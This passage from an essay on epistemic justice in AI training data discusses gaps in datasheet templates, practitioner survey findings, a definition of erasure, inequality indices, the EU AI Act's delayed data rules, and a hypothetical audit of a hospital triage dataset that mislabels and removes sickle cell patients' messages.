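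*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that no training dataset enter a registry without a datasheet. But Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. Builders write their own datasheets, and outsiders usually need the data to check them.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on annotation. Its questions for dataset builders cover which perspectives they sought or screened out, how much they paid annotators, what patterns they found in disagreements, and whether annotators can later withdraw their labels. In its invented example, a team recruits people who have experienced online harassment to label 20,000 tweets for toxicity, then rejects anyone who fails to mark several tweets that the team considers unambiguously toxic.

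Publishing that rule is useful, because the rule could exclude someone who recognises one of the "unambiguous" tweets as a joke between friends. But the template has no question about whether rejected applicants could explain their answers. The three templates together touch on all five requirements and leave a gap in each:

| Requirement | What the templates cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
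| Fair credibility | Who the annotators were, how they disagreed, and how their labels became final ones | Whose labels the builder overruled, and whether anyone heard their reasons |
| Adequate concepts | The instructions, and how the builder tested their wording | Which categories people asked for and did not get |
| A share in decisions | Who created and funded the dataset, and how contact with annotators influenced the work | Whose objections changed the design, and who could have stopped it |
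| Community control and benefit | Consent, withdrawal, pay, licences and fees | Who receives the fees, and who can refuse new uses on a community's behalf |
| Open records that people can contest | Cleaning steps, contact details and known errors | Whose text the cleaning removed, and which complaints the builder rejected |

Builders can add the missing questions to the datasheet template, which Gebru and colleagues expect people to adapt. Getting honest answers is harder, since a truthful entry may embarrass the company. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a datasheet can even create legal risks for the organisation.

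### Obstacles inside organisations

*Advancing Data Equity* points to other obstacles. It reports on a late 2023 survey of 47 people who work on language datasets in the United States, and a 90-minute online discussion with five practitioners the following March. Among those surveyed, 36 had collected or annotated training data, but only 11 had worked on reducing bias in it. Twenty-eight said that seeking variety in the data did not apply to their job or was not an important factor. Yet 45 thought that the backgrounds of the people who work on a dataset can affect how it turns out.

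When the researchers asked about involving people from different communities, 28 respondents said they had considered it and 19 said they had not. Eighteen described how they would do it or had done it, for example through an advisory board. One respondent said the data usually existed before their own work began, so communities had nothing left to help decide.

Participants named mostly organisational obstacles. A language engineer said that once someone identifies bias, it can be expensive to fix and can damage the company's reputation, which gives the company a reason not to look for it. The group also mentioned short contracts that do not meet workers' basic needs, and companies that look for the most data at the lowest cost before they think about diversity. Another participant complained that companies sell annotation as low-skilled gig work that anyone could do.

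The engineer had spent about two years as an annotator and recalled that deadlines made speed matter more than quality. In the survey, however, 32 people chose quality as a measure of annotators' success and 15 chose speed. Some respondents may have described what their employers claim to value.

The sample is small, and its participants are probably more interested in fairness than practitioners in general, because the researchers recruited partly through AI fairness networks. If so, the share of practitioners with experience of reducing bias may be even lower in the field as a whole. The researchers also conclude that practitioners want equity to extend beyond demographic representation to "epistemic justice". None of the practitioners they quote uses that phrase, so this is better read as the researchers' interpretation.

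Because of these obstacles, a builder should start the documentation during labelling. An annotator whose contract ends with the labelling will not be there six months later to explain a dispute, so someone needs to record disputes as they happen. An interview by a colleague from another team, like those in the data statements workshop, would take a few hours and might expose omissions that the builder would rather not notice.

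### What counts as erasure

Every dataset leaves out most of what people have written, so an auditor needs a way to tell erasure from ordinary selection. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* defines erasure through six components, which the auditor has to fill in for each case.

The paper discusses "generative hermeneutical erasure", Mollema's 2025 term for generative AI's erasure of certain ways of knowing. One of Mollema's examples is a model that falls back on a Western worldview when someone asks, "What gives life to the body?" Suppose a student in New Zealand puts this question to a chatbot, which replies only with an account of oxygen, blood and cells. The components might then look like this:

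| Component | What the auditor specifies | The student's question |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what may have disappeared | Māori accounts of life, which include *mauri*, a life force |
| Object of analysis | Where to look | The chatbot's answer |
| Background conditions | The unjust pattern that the answer might repeat | Colonial suppression of Māori knowledge |
| Base knowledge | What the answer ought to reflect | Biology, and what Māori people have written about life |
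| Alternative | A better answer that repeats the pattern less | An explanation of the biology that also introduces *mauri* |
| De-emphasis | How the actual answer gives the target less weight | It never mentions *mauri* |

An answer erases its target if an alternative drawing on the same base knowledge gives the target more weight and does less to repeat the injustice. Māori people already have the concept of *mauri*, so, despite Mollema's label, the wrong would be closer to contributory injustice than to hermeneutical injustice.

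Whether an omission counts as erasure can depend on the base knowledge. If the student had asked for help with a biology worksheet, an answer about oxygen and cells would reflect everything it should, and leaving out *mauri* would probably not be erasure. Similarly, a summary of a news article can't erase someone's nationality if the article never mentioned it.

The alternative is the hardest component to specify. Mollema asks how a model should respond to support several ways of knowing, and a chatbot that listed every tradition's account of life would be useless. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* still recommends describing the better answer as precisely as possible. An auditor who writes down her alternative gives other people something specific to object to.

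*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* reviews nine earlier studies of erasure and finds that they rarely do this. One study measured "geographic erasure" by how often a language model completed phrases such as "I am from" with each country's name. It compared the results with each country's share of the world's English speakers, but the paper finds it unclear why the two should match. Anyone who treats every departure from population shares in a dataset as erasure makes the same unexplained assumption.

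Researchers developed this definition to analyze the outputs of AI systems. They note that it could also be used to analyze the selection or annotation of training data, but they leave that to future work.

### Can a score capture the wrong?

An auditor might prefer a number. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* represents 12 kinds of epistemic injustice as gaps between an ideal condition, I\*, and the actual one, I:

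Δ = |I\* − I|

Under ideal testimonial justice, a speaker's credibility matches her reliability. If an annotator is right about 90% of posts but her manager treats her as though she were right about 60%, her credibility deficit is |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.3.

The paper then borrows indices from economics and related fields to measure how unevenly a good such as credibility is spread across people. One is the Jain index, which divides the square of the total by the number of people times the sum of the squares. Suppose five annotators each propose five changes to the guidelines. The manager accepts four changes from each of the first four annotators and none from the fifth. The index is

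J = (4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 0)² / (5 × (4² + 4² + 4² + 4² + 0²)) = 256 / 320 = 0.8.

A value of 1 means everyone has the same amount, and the lowest possible value for five people is 0.2. Here, 0.8 matches the four-fifths of annotators whose proposals had any success.

Other indices give different results for the same five numbers. The Gini index, for which 0 means equality, is only 0.2. The Atkinson index has a setting for how much weight to put on the people with least. When that setting is 1, the index is 1, its maximum, because one person has nothing. Choosing an index therefore involves judging how much it matters to exclude one person.

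None of these figures shows why the fifth annotator had no proposals accepted. Her proposals may have been poor, or the manager may have stopped reading her messages because of her accent. The index is 0.8 in both cases, although only the second is an injustice. If the manager had accepted exactly one proposal from each annotator and left the rest unread, the index would be a perfect 1.

The deficit formula comes closer to measuring the wrong, because it compares the credibility a person gets with the credibility she deserves. But the auditor must know how much she deserves, which is often the point in dispute. In the newspaper example, an auditor who estimated reliability from agreement with the majority would rate the three wheelchair users as unreliable, and so find little or no credibility deficit. The formula also ignores the direction of the gap, so an annotator the manager trusts too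 much can have the same score as one he trusts too little.

The formula for hermeneutical injustice compares the concepts in a society's shared stock with those that a person can use. When Carmita Wood applied for benefits, the shared stock had no concept of sexual harassment, so her deficit on this point would, oddly, be zero. The paper's separate formula for hermeneutical marginalisation, which measures participation in making shared concepts, could capture her case. The formula for contributory injustice takes as its ideal that all of a marginalised group's concepts enter the shared stock, so it would count even the justified rejection of a mistaken concept as a shortfall.

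The paper acknowledges that its scores do not fully capture the wrong and that a poor proxy could hide the harm. The scores measure traces that injustice may leave. An auditor can still learn from them where to look and whether things are getting worse, especially if she uses more than one.

A simulation in the paper shows why one index is not enough. It modelled a social media platform with 100 users in two equal groups, and gave extra influence either to one group or to a random half of the users. The random boost increased overall inequality in attention more, but boosting one group separated the groups much more sharply, which only an index that compared groups could detect. An auditor who relied on an overall index would have concluded that favouring one group was the milder policy.

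### What the EU AI Act requires

Some builders will soon have a legal reason to examine their data. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires data for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be relevant and sufficiently representative.

That duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment postpones the rules for high-risk systems and simplifies documentation duties for smaller companies. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A summary by the law firm Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*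 (2026), adds that the Act's core requirements remain.

Companies that follow the EU's harmonised technical standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Builders therefore have no harmonised standard for deciding when data is "sufficiently representative".

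The duty to use representative data mainly secures the coverage that demographic representation already offers. It could also support fair credibility by making builders seek out people nobody has asked. "Relevant" might cover adequate concepts, since labels that omit something essential to a system's purpose arguably make the data less relevant. But a builder could use relevant and representative data without giving anyone a share in decisions, control over the data or a way to contest it, all of which epistemic justice requires.

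### An audit of a dataset that meets its quotas

Suppose a hospital group hires a company to build a dataset of messages that patients send through an app. Software trained on it will determine which messages a nurse reads first. The company collects 31,250 messages, deletes 4% of them and labels the remaining 30,000 as "urgent", "routine" or "administrative". Three annotators label each message, and the company keeps the majority label.

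Of the hospitals' patients, 51% are women, 14% are black and 22% are over 65. The messages and the 50 annotators match all three figures to within one percentage point, and the datasheet reports this accurately.

An auditor looks closely at sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain called crises. Most of the hospitals' sickle cell patients are black, and some have complained that staff suspect them of exaggerating to get strong painkillers. Only one of the 50 annotators has any experience of the disease, so the auditor works with a specialist nurse and a group of patients.

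To test for fair credibility, she asks for every annotator's labels and comments, and for hospital records to compare them with. She finds 80 messages from sickle cell patients who reported severe pain and were admitted to hospital within a day. The majority label was "routine" for 44 of them (55%), compared with 50 of 200 similar messages (25%) from patients with kidney stones, which can also be extremely painful. A gap this wide would very rarely occur by chance.

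Annotators had left comments such as "just after morphine" on 19 of the 44 messages about sickle cell disease, compared with one of the 50 about kidney stones, so the gap may reflect suspicion of the patients and not just unfamiliarity with the disease. The comparison may understate the problem, because if hospital staff share the annotators' suspicion, they will have admitted only the sickest sickle cell patients, whose messages should have seemed especially urgent.

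The dataset fails this requirement. The company should have people who know about sickle cell disease relabel the messages, and it should keep the original labels for comparison. The guidelines should state that asking for a strong painkiller is not evidence of lying. Hiring more Black annotators would not be enough, since many of them would know no more about the disease than their colleagues.

To check whether the schema's concepts are adequate, the auditor asks for its earlier versions and every request to change it. She also has ten patients sort 50 messages into their own categories. The patients separate a crisis from its warning signs, when fluids, warmth and an early dose of medicine at home may keep someone out of hospital. The schema has no label for a message that is not urgent yet but could be in a few hours. Two annotators had asked for one, and the company never replied, so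 the dataset fails this check too. Adding an "urgent soon" label and relabeling the affected messages would fix this. The label would also help patients with other conditions that can worsen quickly, such as asthma.

The evidence that people shared in decisions is dated minutes and the drafts from before and after each meeting. The company had convened a panel of 12 patients, balanced by age, sex and ethnicity, but it met only once, after the company had finished the schema. The panel asked for a guarantee that no message would wait more than four hours, whatever score the software gave it. The request appears in the minutes as "noted", but nothing changed, so the company fails this check too. It should bring the panel back before release, give it the power to delay the release, and either adopt the four-hour limit or explain in writing why it won't.

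The dataset does better on community control and benefit. The auditor asks for the contract, the deletion log and any requests the company refused. The contract lets the patients' association veto new uses, and in March the association turned down an insurer that wanted to buy the messages. Five patients had asked the company to delete their messages, and none of those messages appears in the current version. The hospitals will use the software free of charge, and the annotators earn an hourly wage that covers time spent on training and questions. The dataset passes, although sickle cell patients will gain little from the software until the company corrects their labels.

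Finally, the auditor checks whether the records are open and whether anyone can contest them. The datasheet records that the company deleted messages of fewer than four words, but not whose messages they were. When she asks for the figures, she learns that the rule removed 66 of the 600 messages from sickle cell patients, or 11%, compared with 4% of all messages. People in severe pain write short messages like "crisis, bad one", which the rule deletes.

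If the rule had removed the patients' messages at the overall rate, they would have lost 24, but it removed 42 more than that. Even if all 42 came from black patients, black patients' share of the dataset would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points, too little for a check of the quotas to reveal.

The deletions fit the definition of erasure. The target is sickle cell patients' reports of pain, and the object of analysis is the cleaned dataset, which should reflect what patients wrote to the hospitals. The rule removes many of those reports, which repeats a pattern of ignoring these patients' pain. A dataset that kept short messages would repeat that pattern less.

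The auditor also writes to the contact address in the datasheet, as any patient could. Someone replies politely within two days but has no authority to change anything, so the dataset fails this requirement as well. The company should restore the short messages and publish deletion rates for each condition with enough patients to protect their privacy. It should also name a person who can order corrections and must answer complaints within 30 days. A month after the company reports making these changes, the auditor should write to the address again.
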